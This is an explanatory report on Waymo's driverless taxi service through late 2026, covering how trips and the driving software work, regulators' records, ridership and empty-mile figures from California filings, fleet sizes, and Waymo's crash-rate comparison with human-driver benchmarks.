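# Waymo's driverless taxi service: ridership, safety record and reliability

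## Waymo's service and what reliability means

Waymo, an American company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. It runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, which operated in 15 cities in mid-November 2026, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The Waymo Driver is the company's name for the sensors, computers and software that drive the car.

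Waymo's service is so large that debates about whether autonomous driving works in everyday use are mostly about Waymo's record. Several organizations keep parts of that record, each for its own purpose, and "reliable" means different things in different parts.

### How a trip works

Passengers order rides on a phone, much as they would from any ride-hailing company, for trips within Waymo's service area. In most cities they use Waymo's own app. In early 2026 riders in Atlanta and Austin could order the cars only through Uber, according to 99.3 The Box's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*. Popa (2026) noted in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* that Lyft began offering them in Nashville around the end of August.

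The car drives itself to the pick-up point. A dome on its roof shows the rider's initials, and a rider who booked through Uber unlocks the doors with the Uber app, according to 9to5Google. The car is either a white Jaguar I-Pace or, increasingly, an Ojai, a four-passenger van built by the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr. Ojais make up most of the fleet in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas. Parents in Phoenix and Nashville can link accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17, and Waymo has specially trained staff to support these riders.

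While the car moves, its software repeats a cycle of sensing, prediction and planning many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser pulses that measure distance) detect the surroundings, and the software combines their signals with a detailed map to locate the car and everything near it. It then estimates several paths that each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian might take over the next few seconds, and how likely each path is. Finally, it chooses a path and a speed that make progress, obey the traffic rules and stay clear of the likely paths of others. If a cyclist is coming up behind a double-parked van, for example, the software should assign a high probability to the cyclist swinging out into the lane, and the car should slow before that happens.

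This cycle does not work in some scenes. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light, or a road crew may place cones in a pattern that doesn't match the lanes on the map. The car can then slow or stop and request remote assistance from human staff, who answer questions sent by the car or suggest a path. They look at the camera images and might confirm that a lane is closed. They do not steer the car continuously; the Waymo Driver still does the driving. A quick answer delays the passenger by a few seconds, but a slow or wrong one can leave the car standing in traffic until someone comes to move it.

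### The terms behind the figures

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale maintained by SAE, their professional society. Many new private cars have Level 2 systems. These handle steering and speed together, but the human must watch the road at all times, according to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. A Level 3 system drives by itself but needs a person ready to take over on request. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means the automation does all the driving within stated limits and needs no human ready to take over. Level 5 would have no such limits.

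The difference between Levels 2 and 4 matters for reliability. When a Level 2 system can't handle a situation, an attentive driver is supposed to step in. A Waymo operates at Level 4, and its passenger may be asleep in the back, so the system has to bring itself to a safe condition. That usually means stopping, and a stop that protects the passenger may block traffic behind it.

Those "stated limits" are the operating domain: the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the system is allowed to drive. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) pointed out that the service reaches only certain parts of each city. The domain also changes. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5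 cities* (2026). Waymo had begun offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, but a year later California removed freeways from the domain. A crash rate therefore applies to the roads the cars were driving on at the time, and years of good results on city streets are weak evidence about freeways.

Rider-only miles are miles driven with no human driver in the car, whether or not a passenger is aboard. The term can be misleading because it includes miles driven by empty cars, such as those on their way to a depot. Empty miles belong in a crash rate because an empty car can hit a pedestrian as easily as a full one, but they make total mileage a poor measure of how much travel the service provides. Waymo counted 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026.

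The usual crash measure is incidents per million miles, the number of vehicles involved in a given kind of crash divided by the millions of miles driven. A fleet with 6 vehicles in injury crashes over 12 million miles has a rate of 0.5. A rate is more informative than a count because a fleet that doubles its driving will probably have more crashes even if it is getting safer. Analysts compare this rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human-driven vehicles in the same areas. The measure is based on vehicles rather than crashes because the benchmark is too. When two human-driven cars collide, both are counted, just as both cars' miles are included in the total distance.

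Measuring the rate of a rare harm reliably takes very long driving distances. Waymo's data page gives a human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury-or-worse crashes per million miles, or about one every five million miles. These are crashes in which police record an incapacitating injury or a death. Waymo passed its first million rider-only miles in January 2023 with no reported injuries, but an average human driver would most likely also have covered that distance without a serious-injury crash. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* acknowledged that the mileage was not a meaningful measure of progress without context.

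### From the Google project to 15 metropolitan areas

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into a separate Alphabet company, Waymo, in 2016. The next year Waymo began testing cars with nobody behind the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. It launched a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs in December 2018, at first mostly with human safety drivers. It opened fully driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020.

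Waymo took longer to expand beyond Arizona. In August 2023, California regulators allowed it to charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. Service followed in Los Angeles in 2024 and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Waymo still served only these four cities and its Arizona service area in November 2025, when *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities* (Wessling, 2025) described its plans.

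The number of metropolitan areas with commercial Waymo service tripled in ten months. Miami took its first public riders in January 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities*. Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando opened together in February, bringing the total to ten, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Nashville joined in April. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened on September 1, which brought Waymo's count to 14 in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and Las Vegas opened on September 14. Herger's *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026) put the new total at 16, but adding Las Vegas to Waymo's count gives 15, which matches Paoletto's later figure.

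Waymo opens service in a new city in stages. It first drives with a trained specialist in the car, then without one but with only employees as passengers, then with members of the public invited from a waiting list. Only after that can anyone hail a car. In Houston, the invitation stage lasted about six months, from February to August 20, 2026, and more than 100,000 people rode in that time. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo had planned to open to paying riders in London in September, but as of late August it still had none of the three approvals it needs.

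Because Waymo has grown so rapidly, its long record comes from few places. Its mileage total through June 2026 covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but not the ten areas that opened in 2026.

### Who keeps the record

NHTSA can require crash reports and safety recalls. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes in which the automated system was running at the time or within the preceding 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current terms. A company has five days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Less serious crashes go in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated car was the only vehicle involved,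 or if it struck something. The duty to report begins when someone alleges a crash, even if the company has not verified it.

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how far their cars have driven, so the federal data show the number of crashes but not the crash rate. The agency turned down requests in 2026 to add mileage, and it also declined to collect near misses, because the reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects and not to compare companies. If the reports point to a safety defect, NHTSA can investigate further, and the manufacturer must file a recall. For a driverless car this is often a software recall, a formal safety-defect filing in which the fix is a software update.

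The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether and where a company may sell driverless rides in the state. In August 2026 it allowed Waymo to add San Diego and Sacramento (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). It can also require quarterly filings on trips and mileage. Companies in its deployment program have had to report trip locations by census tract, along with counts of collisions, citations, complaints, and pick-ups or drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb. For years the filings did not fully cover stalled cars. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* addressed this by requiring detail on "stoppage events", which CPUC describes as situations where cars "have stopped and are not moving when they should be". These rules don't apply in Phoenix or Atlanta, where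 the commission has no authority.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for testing and deployment, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke them. Since July 1, 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance (The Washington Times, 2026). The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Arguments about self-driving cars often cite disengagements, which are moments in testing when the automated system hands over control or a test driver takes it. This statistic is of little use for the taxi service, because the DMV does not require disengagement reports for operations under a deployment permit.

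The fourth part of the record is the safety data page, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. The company takes the crashes from its reports to NHTSA and lists the report numbers, so outsiders can check which crashes it included. Waymo counts the miles itself. CPUC filings offer some check on the California mileage, but outside researchers calculating crash rates for other states depend largely on Waymo's figures.

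### Three senses of reliability

Reliability can mean that the cars are seldom in crashes that hurt people. Waymo usually makes its case in this sense, which also has the most evidence behind it. That evidence consists of insurance claims and comparisons of incidents per million miles with a human benchmark. The main difficulty is making the human figures comparable.

Reliability can also mean that the cars behave lawfully and sensibly when something unusual happens, such as a construction closure, a police stop or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights. Crash rates are a poor test of this. The California DMV imposed its freeway ban after incidents that included three Waymo cars driving into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. By Waymo's account there were no injuries or collisions, so the incident would not count towards any crash rate. Evidence of this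 kind comes mostly from single cases in recalls, regulators' orders and police notices, often without any figure for how many similar situations the cars handled well.

A passenger in a hurry, or a bus driver stuck behind a stationary robotaxi, cares whether the car can finish its trip without stalling, blocking others or needing help. In July 2026 Quartz (2026) described a group of Waymo cars in San Francisco that sat in gridlock long enough to run down their batteries. The evidence on such problems includes stoppage reports and remote assistance data, which are more limited than the crash data.

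These properties can conflict, because a cautious system tends to stop when it is uncertain. A hypothetical fleet, for example, drives 10 million rider-only miles and starts a million trips in a quarter. Human drivers on the same streets have 4 any-injury crashes per million miles (crashes in which at least one person, inside or outside the car, is reported injured), so the benchmark predicts 40. The fleet has 8, or 0.8 per million miles, which is 80 percent lower. But one trip in 200 ends with the car stuck in a traffic lane until staff resolve the problem, which makes 5,000 stalls in the quarter. The stalls injure nobody, so they don't affect the crash rate. Even though passengers have a 99.5 percent chance of an uninterrupted trip, the city's fire department has to steer around about 55 new obstructions a day.

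Suppose the engineers then change the software so that cars keep going in doubtful cases where they used to stop. Stalls fall to 1,000. Injury crashes rise to 12, and cars drive past barriers into closed construction lanes 60 times without hitting anyone. The injury rate is still 70 percent below the human benchmark and far more trips reach their destination, but a regulator would have good grounds for restricting the permit.

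## Rides, miles and fleet size

In mid-November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to a company spokesperson in Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). This latest national figure is approximate because Waymo and Alphabet release national counts as round numbers, at irregular intervals. Quarterly filings to the CPUC give exact trip counts, but only for California.

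### The national count

Waymo was giving about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023. In April 2025, Alphabet reported 250,000 paid rides a week. *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership* describes this as a fivefold increase in a year, which implies about 50,000 in April 2024. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo announced more than 400,000 in February 2026. The forecasting site FutureSearch reports that Waymo announced 500,000 in late March. The last column of the table gives the steady monthly growth rate that would turn each figure into the next.

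| Date | Rides per week | Growth per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | about 10,000 | – |
| April 2024 | about 50,000 (inferred) | 16% |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 15% |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 12% |
| Early February 2026 | more than 400,000 | 5% |
| Late March 2026 | 500,000 | 15% |
| November 17, 2026 | more than 500,000 | above zero, size unknown |

Ridership grew about 15 percent a month until early 2025, then about 6 percent a month between April 2025 and March 2026. Percentage growth tends to fall as a business gets larger, and Waymo's absolute growth increased. Its weekly total rose by about 17,000 rides each month in the year to April 2025, and by about 23,000 each month in the eleven months after that.

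The apparent jump in ridership in early 2026 is probably an effect of rounding. Waymo's announced figure rose from 400,000 to 500,000 weekly rides over seven weeks, but the true number in early February was likely already well above 400,000. Ridership in California barely changed, averaging about 305,000 rides a week in February and 308,000 in March, based on monthly totals from Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the CPUC filings. If the announced figures were exact, weekly rides in the rest of the country would have had to double, from about 95,000 to 192,000. Waymo opened in four cities in February, but with small fleets and only for invited riders.

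The published national figure did not rise after March. According to FutureSearch, Alphabet gave no weekly count with its results in July or October, and the November statement only added "more than" to the March number. FutureSearch estimates that the real figure is between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. The California filings allow a rough check. The state had about 62 percent of Waymo's rides in March. If it still had that share in September, when it reached 357,000 rides a week, the national total was about 580,000. That would mean weekly rides had grown by 2 to 3 percent a month since March, adding about 14,000 each month, fewer than before. The estimate may be low, because California's share had been falling (it was about 72 percent in April 2025) and Waymo opened in several cities elsewhere after March.

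Waymo aimed for one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, the Miami Herald reported in May. Reaching that from 500,000 in late March required growth of 8 percent a month for nine months, a rate Waymo had not sustained since early 2025. It will almost certainly miss the target. FutureSearch expects the next announced figure, in early 2027, to be around 650,000 and gives a million only a remote chance. Late 2026 has also been bad for ridership. After California banned its cars from freeways on November 11, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Storms then interrupted the Bay Area service for about two days from November 23.

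Waymo's annual totals are consistent with its weekly announcements. The company counted 15 million rides in 2025, an average of 288,000 a week and more than three times its 2024 volume. Its monthly California filings for 2025 add up to 10.5 million rides, or 70 percent of the total. The filings cover only one state, but they are a meaningful check on the announcements because any inflation of the national total would have to be in the other 30 percent.

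### The California filings

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, its busiest month there according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Comparing the same month each year removes seasonal effects. Waymo completed 38,473 rides in September 2023, the month after it received permission to charge throughout San Francisco, 354,124 in September 2024 and 1,016,546 in September 2025. Annual growth slowed from 820 percent to 187 percent and then to 50 percent. The increase in monthly rides also shrank, from 662,000 in the year to September 2025 to 512,000 in the following year.

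Most of the growth in that last year came before the spring. The previous weekly peak was 330,400 rides, in April 2026, and September was only about 8 percent above it. Ridership fell after April, to an average of about 315,000 rides a week in June and about 288,000 across July and August, then rose 24 percent in September. The third quarter had 4.08 million rides, 3 percent fewer than the second.

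The summer freeway pause is the most likely cause of the dip. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May after trouble in construction zones and began putting them back at the end of July. Without freeways, some trips took much longer, particularly those between San Francisco and Silicon Valley, so passengers had good reason to choose another service. Hubbard points out that the timing of the pause matches both the dip and the recovery.

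However, the pause doesn't explain the whole dip. Cars were off the freeways for all of June, yet ridership that month was 9 percent higher than the average for July and August, when freeway access was starting to return. Something else must have reduced rides after June. It might have been an ordinary summer lull, but the record is too short to tell, because protests distorted the summer of 2025 and the service was growing too fast in 2024 for a lull to show. Trip lengths also fit the freeway explanation poorly. The average ride rose from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third, even though freeways were available for only part of the time. Hubbard suggests that a larger service area and airport trips may have contributed to the increase.

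Permit delays also limited Waymo's growth. The company had applied to expand into more of Northern and Southern California, and in July a delayed decision was still holding it back, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026). CPUC (2026) ruled on the request in a letter of August 14, and ridership jumped in September. A missing permit can explain why ridership didn't grow in early summer, but not why it fell. The new territory may not have contributed much by September. Waymo's reporting area grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 tracts in 18 counties, but the company said it would expand gradually, and the public filings don't show the number of trips in each tract.

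Weak ridership in the summer of 2025 inflates some of Waymo's later growth rates. Waymo suspended some service that June during protests and vandalism in Los Angeles and San Francisco, as Donnelly recalled in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*. Rides fell by a third from May to June and took until August to recover. Compared with those low numbers, rides were up 89 percent year over year in the second quarter of 2026 and 53 percent in the third. Hubbard considers the 50 percent growth in September 2026 the fairest comparison because ridership had recovered by September 2025.

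Completed rides also slightly outnumber paid rides. About 96 percent of California trips in 2025 were paid, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. The free share was probably larger in the summer of 2026, because Waymo began carrying passengers in its new Ojai vans in June but could not yet charge for those rides in California. Platform Aeronaut also treats its monthly totals for 2026 as minimums, because some values are missing from Waymo's filings. Neither problem is large enough to change the trend.

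Donnelly cites CPUC figures showing that Uber and Lyft together provide roughly 25 to 27 million trips a month in California. Waymo's record month was about 6 percent of that.

### Empty miles

A ride-hailing car in service drives with no ride assigned, on the way to a pick-up, or with a passenger aboard. Operators report the miles in each category to the CPUC, and the first two categories together make up the empty miles. The table compares the last two quarters, using Platform Aeronaut's totals for the second quarter and Hubbard's figures for the third.

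| California | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.22 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28.1 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles with a passenger | 16.6 million | 17.3 million |
| Empty miles | 11.6 million | 16.0 million |
| Empty share | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Miles driven per ride | 6.7 | 8.2 |

Waymo drove about 5.2 million more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and about 85 percent of the extra miles were driven without a passenger. Miles with no ride assigned rose by half. The share of miles driven with a passenger aboard had risen from 44 percent in May 2024 to 59 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but it fell to 52 percent in the third.

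Hubbard offers three possible reasons for the increase. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, so more cars were driving around waiting for a request. It may have been sending cars into areas it planned to open. Or the fleet may have been badly distributed while only some freeways were available. The first explanation fits July and August, when rides fell. The second fits the timing of the CPUC's approval, but the approval came halfway through the quarter, so expansion could explain the whole increase only if cars drove a great deal in the new counties within about six weeks. Monthly mileage for the quarter would help distinguish between these two explanations.

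Some empty driving is useful, because a taxi has to get to its next customer and cars that wait close to likely customers can make pick-ups faster. But empty miles use electricity and road space, and they carry no passenger who could be hurt. They are also the main reason California's miles rose 18 percent in a quarter when its rides fell 3 percent.

National mileage has also grown much faster than the announced number of rides. Waymo was adding about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and its total had passed 300 million by late October, according to Fraga (2026) in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. FutureSearch puts weekly mileage at about 3.9 million in the second quarter and 6 million by November 24, and treats this increase of about 50 percent as a sign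 that ridership is well above 500,000. It is reasonable to infer that ridership has risen, but if the rest of the country resembles California, much of the additional mileage was driven without passengers.

### Cars in each city

Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown from September 1, before service opened in Las Vegas. Most of the figures are minimums, so the number of cars per unit of area in the last column is approximate.

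| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (square miles) | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 | 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 | 7.5 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 | 1.4 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 | 2.0 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
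| Orlando | over 50 | 60 | 0.8 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | dozens each | 50 to just over 60 each | – |

Waymo had at least 3,800 cars, more than two-thirds of them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its service in 15 cities is therefore large in three places, moderate in three more and small in the rest. The fleet has since grown, from 3,871 cars in June to the 4,488 covered by Waymo's recall filings in November, according to FutureSearch.

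The average number of rides per car can be estimated by assuming that every car counted was available to passengers and that rides were spread evenly over the week. In January 2025, Waymo had more than 150,000 paid rides a week and around 700 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), which is about 31 rides per car per day. In May 2026, with 500,000 rides a week and the roughly 3,800 cars in that month's recall, the average was about 19 a day. In November, it was about 16 if weekly ridership was still 500,000, or 21 if it was 650,000.

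The average car therefore seems to give between a third and a half fewer rides a day than in early 2025. Part of the decline may come from a difference in how the cars were counted. A recall covers every car with the affected software, including those under repair, in testing or in cities that have not opened, while the 700 cars of January 2025 may have been a narrower count. Waymo has also put cars into new cities where it restricted the number of customers, which probably did reduce rides per car. California's fleet appears busier than the average. Its 357,000 weekly rides in September, divided among the 2,100 or more cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, come to at most 24 a day per car.

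Even 16 rides a day is a lot by the standards of human drivers. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the average Waymo on Uber's network in Austin and Atlanta completed more trips a day than 99 percent of the company's drivers, according to Business Insider's *The average Waymo robotaxi completes more trips per day*. Much of the difference comes from working hours, since many Uber drivers work part-time and a robotaxi stops only for charging, cleaning and repairs. The comparison still shows that Waymo's cars spend much of the day in working order.

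Fleet figures can also be used to check higher estimates of ridership. Herger guessed that Waymo might be giving 4 million rides a month nationally, or more than 900,000 a week. This was based on 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, scaled up by the number of cars. But the filings show about 1.35 million rides in June for all of California, including Los Angeles. Scaling up from California's September rides and 2,100 cars instead gives about 2.8 million a month, or 650,000 a week. This is probably still a little high, because it assumes that cars in newly opened cities are as busy as those in San Francisco.

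### Prices and waiting times

There is little public evidence on what passengers pay and how long they wait. Alphabet does not report Waymo's revenue separately but includes it in a division called Other Bets, whose revenue comes mainly from autonomous transport and internet services. That revenue was $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 8 percent on the year before, according to Hong, while Waymo's California rides rose 53 percent. Either Waymo earned less per ride or another business in the division shrank, and the published accounts don't show which.

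The division's operating loss grew from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion over the same period. Waymo's share of the loss is not public, but the company still relies on outside money. It raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Fares may therefore not cover the full cost of the service, and ridership may be higher than it would be if they did.

The best measure of availability is the share of ride requests that end in a completed trip. In California it stayed between 95.0 and 95.9 percent in every quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker. In the last quarter, 4.5 percent of 3.9 million requests failed, which is about 175,000 requests, or 1,900 a day. The percentage doesn't distinguish between requests that failed because no car was free, because the customer gave up waiting or because something went wrong with the car. It presumably also leaves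 out people who see a long wait on the app and never make a request. Still, the completion rate held steady while quarterly rides doubled, so Waymo was adding cars about as quickly as it was adding customers.

Until Waymo opens its service to everyone in a city, ridership there depends more on the waiting list than on how long people wait for a car. During that period, Waymo largely sets ridership by deciding how many people to invite and how many cars to supply. In Dallas, it admitted nearly 150,000 riders from an interest list between February and August 4, 2026, when it opened the service to everyone.

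### What demand can prove

Waymo gave about 16 million rides in California in the twelve months to September 2026, with at least a million every month. This is good evidence for some claims about reliability, because Waymo could not have given so many rides if its cars regularly failed to arrive or left passengers stranded partway. It also shows that many people are willing to ride in a car without a driver, which was far from certain when the service began.

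Repeat use would be stronger evidence than total use that people value the service, because returning riders have already tried it. None of the published counts separates regular customers from first-time riders. California's total is too large and steady for curiosity to explain much of it, but curiosity may explain a good deal of the use in new cities. If all 100 of the Dallas cars had been running since late February at the national average of 19 rides a day, they would have given about 300,000 rides by early August, or two for each person admitted from the list.

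Ridership also changes for reasons unrelated to how well the cars drive. It fell by a third in June 2025 because of protests. It rises when Waymo buys more cars, receives a permit, starts serving an airport or gives rides away. Ridership could set a record every month even if the cars were getting slightly worse at driving, as long as the fleet was growing quickly enough.

The most important limit of ridership as evidence of safety is that passengers can't judge the risk of rare, serious harm from their own trips. If Waymo's cars only matched the human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury-or-worse crashes per million miles, a passenger taking two average trips a week would be in such a crash about once in 11,000 years. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, it would be about once in 1,100 years. At half a million trips a week, the more dangerous fleet would have four or five of these crashes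 every week with passengers aboard. The public would certainly hear about them, but through police and crash reports, and any fall in ridership would come afterwards.

Passengers are better able to notice common failures, but even these affect demand only weakly. Someone who rides twice a week and gets stuck on one trip in 200 has a bad experience about once every two years, and may well put up with it. The drivers stuck behind the stopped car can't respond by riding less, because they aren't Waymo's customers.

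Ridership is a poor indicator of such failures, as the freeway problems of 2026 show. May was Waymo's busiest month in California up to that time. According to the state DMV, incidents similar to the construction-zone incursions that later led to the freeway ban occurred on May 18. September set a new ridership record, and six weeks after that month ended, the DMV declared Waymo's driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety.

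## Waymo's own comparison with human drivers

Over 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, 82 percent fewer causing any injury and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed than the benchmark for human drivers predicts. Waymo publishes these results on its safety data page and updates them as NHTSA releases new crash reports. Counting Waymo's crashes and miles is fairly simple, but the human benchmark is much harder to calculate because nobody records every crash that human drivers have or every mile they drive. Most disputes about the results therefore concern the benchmark.

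### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo starts with the crash reports it files under the Standing General Order. It keeps only crashes of cars with no human driver, then removes those in which nothing touched the Waymo and those in which the Waymo was parked in a proper space. Without this step, Waymo would count crashes that the human benchmark ignores, because police databases leave out vehicles that nothing touched and treat parked cars as fixed objects. If a Waymo brakes oddly and another driver swerves into a lamp post, the crash therefore does not count against Waymo, just as it would not count against a human driver who braked the same way.

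Waymo then sorts the remaining crashes by outcome. The any-injury group includes crashes whose reports allege an injury, but some reports list the severity as unknown. In March 2025, staff began reading the case materials for the crashes of unknown severity and adding those that mention an injury, according to release notes from Waymo (2025).

For the serious group, Waymo requests the police report on every crash it first reported as serious or fatal, and counts the crash only if the police record confirms that severity. If the police report has not arrived in time, Waymo marks the crash as "unknown". The count could therefore miss a few serious crashes, including any that Waymo first reported as moderate but police judged incapacitating.

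The next step is to count crashed vehicles for both human drivers and driverless cars, because comparing crashed vehicles with crashes produces a large error. Waymo illustrates this with two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but two vehicles crashed, so the rate is 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car then travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, and its operator also records 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The driverless car has done as well as the human drivers, but comparing its rate with the human figure of 0.5 would make it look twice as dangerous.

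The error is slightly smaller in real data, because some crashes involve only one vehicle. US police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.78 vehicles per crash, according to *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who wrote the paper, found the error in five earlier publications on automated driving.

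Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, also built the original human benchmark. They took police-reported crashes from state databases for the counties where Waymo drove, kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and divided by state estimates of the miles those vehicles travel there. Leaving out freeways raises the benchmark because surface streets have more crashes per mile. The police-reported crash rate was 10 percent higher on surface streets than on all roads in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, and 33 percent higher in San Francisco. The choice of county makes a bigger difference, since before any correction San Francisco had 3.98 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles and Maricopa had 1.24.

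Crash risk also varies within a county, and a taxi fleet spends more of its time in busy districts than the average driver does. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, dealt with this by dividing each county into cells of about half a square mile. They calculated the human crash rate in each cell and averaged the rates in proportion to Waymo's mileage there:

Weighted benchmark = sum over all cells of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

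For example, imagine a county with only two cells, downtown and the suburbs, where human drivers have 6 crashed vehicles per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do a quarter of their driving downtown, so the county average is 3. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 5. A Waymo rate of 4 would therefore be worse than the county average but better than the benchmark.

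In the real data, this weighting raised the San Francisco benchmark by 10 to 47 percent, depending on crash severity, and the Maricopa benchmark by 12 to 20 percent. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7 percent decrease to a 34 percent increase. The cell rates are approximate because police records sometimes give inaccurate locations and the federal mileage data lack detail on many small roads.

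The last step applies only to any-injury crashes, not to serious-injury or airbag crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, whereas Waymo must report every one it knows of. Waymo therefore assumes that police reports capture only 68 percent of human drivers' injury crashes, which raises the human rate by almost half.

### Results and chance

The table shows combined results for the five metropolitan areas. The rates and percentage differences come from Waymo, and the approximate crash counts are calculated from them.

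| Outcome | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo per million miles | Crashes predicted | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | −82% |

For any-injury crashes, multiplying 3.77 by 271.3 predicts about 1,023 crashes. Waymo had about 182, or 841 fewer. The percentage difference is larger for serious crashes, but it depends on a count of only three, so chance could have affected it much more.

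A Poisson interval gives the range of average crash counts that could plausibly have produced the observed count. It is based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur when their average rate is constant. For example, a fleet that averages five serious crashes over a given distance will sometimes have three and sometimes eight. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) sets out the exact version of the interval that Waymo uses.

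The 95 percent interval for Waymo's 3 serious crashes is 0.62 to 8.77. If the true average over this distance were 8.77, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of three or fewer crashes, and if it were 0.62, a 2.5 percent chance of three or more. Compared with the 58 crashes predicted, that is a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. The same method gives 157 to 210 for the 182 any-injury crashes, a reduction of 79 to 85 percent, so luck cannot plausibly explain either result.

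These intervals treat the benchmark as exact and cover only random variation in Waymo's count. They don't account for missing police reports or errors in the estimate of human mileage. They also assume that crashes are independent, which is less certain for a fleet whose cars share much of their software, because one fault could cause several crashes. The result for serious crashes could hold despite sizeable errors, since the reduction would still be 83 percent if the true count were 10 instead of 3.

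### Cities and crash types

| Metropolitan area | Miles (millions) | Any-injury benchmark | Waymo's any-injury rate | Any-injury difference | Airbag difference | Serious-injury difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% | −77% | −90% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% | −84% | −94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% | −77% | −100% |
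| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% | −90% | −100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% | −92% | −100% |

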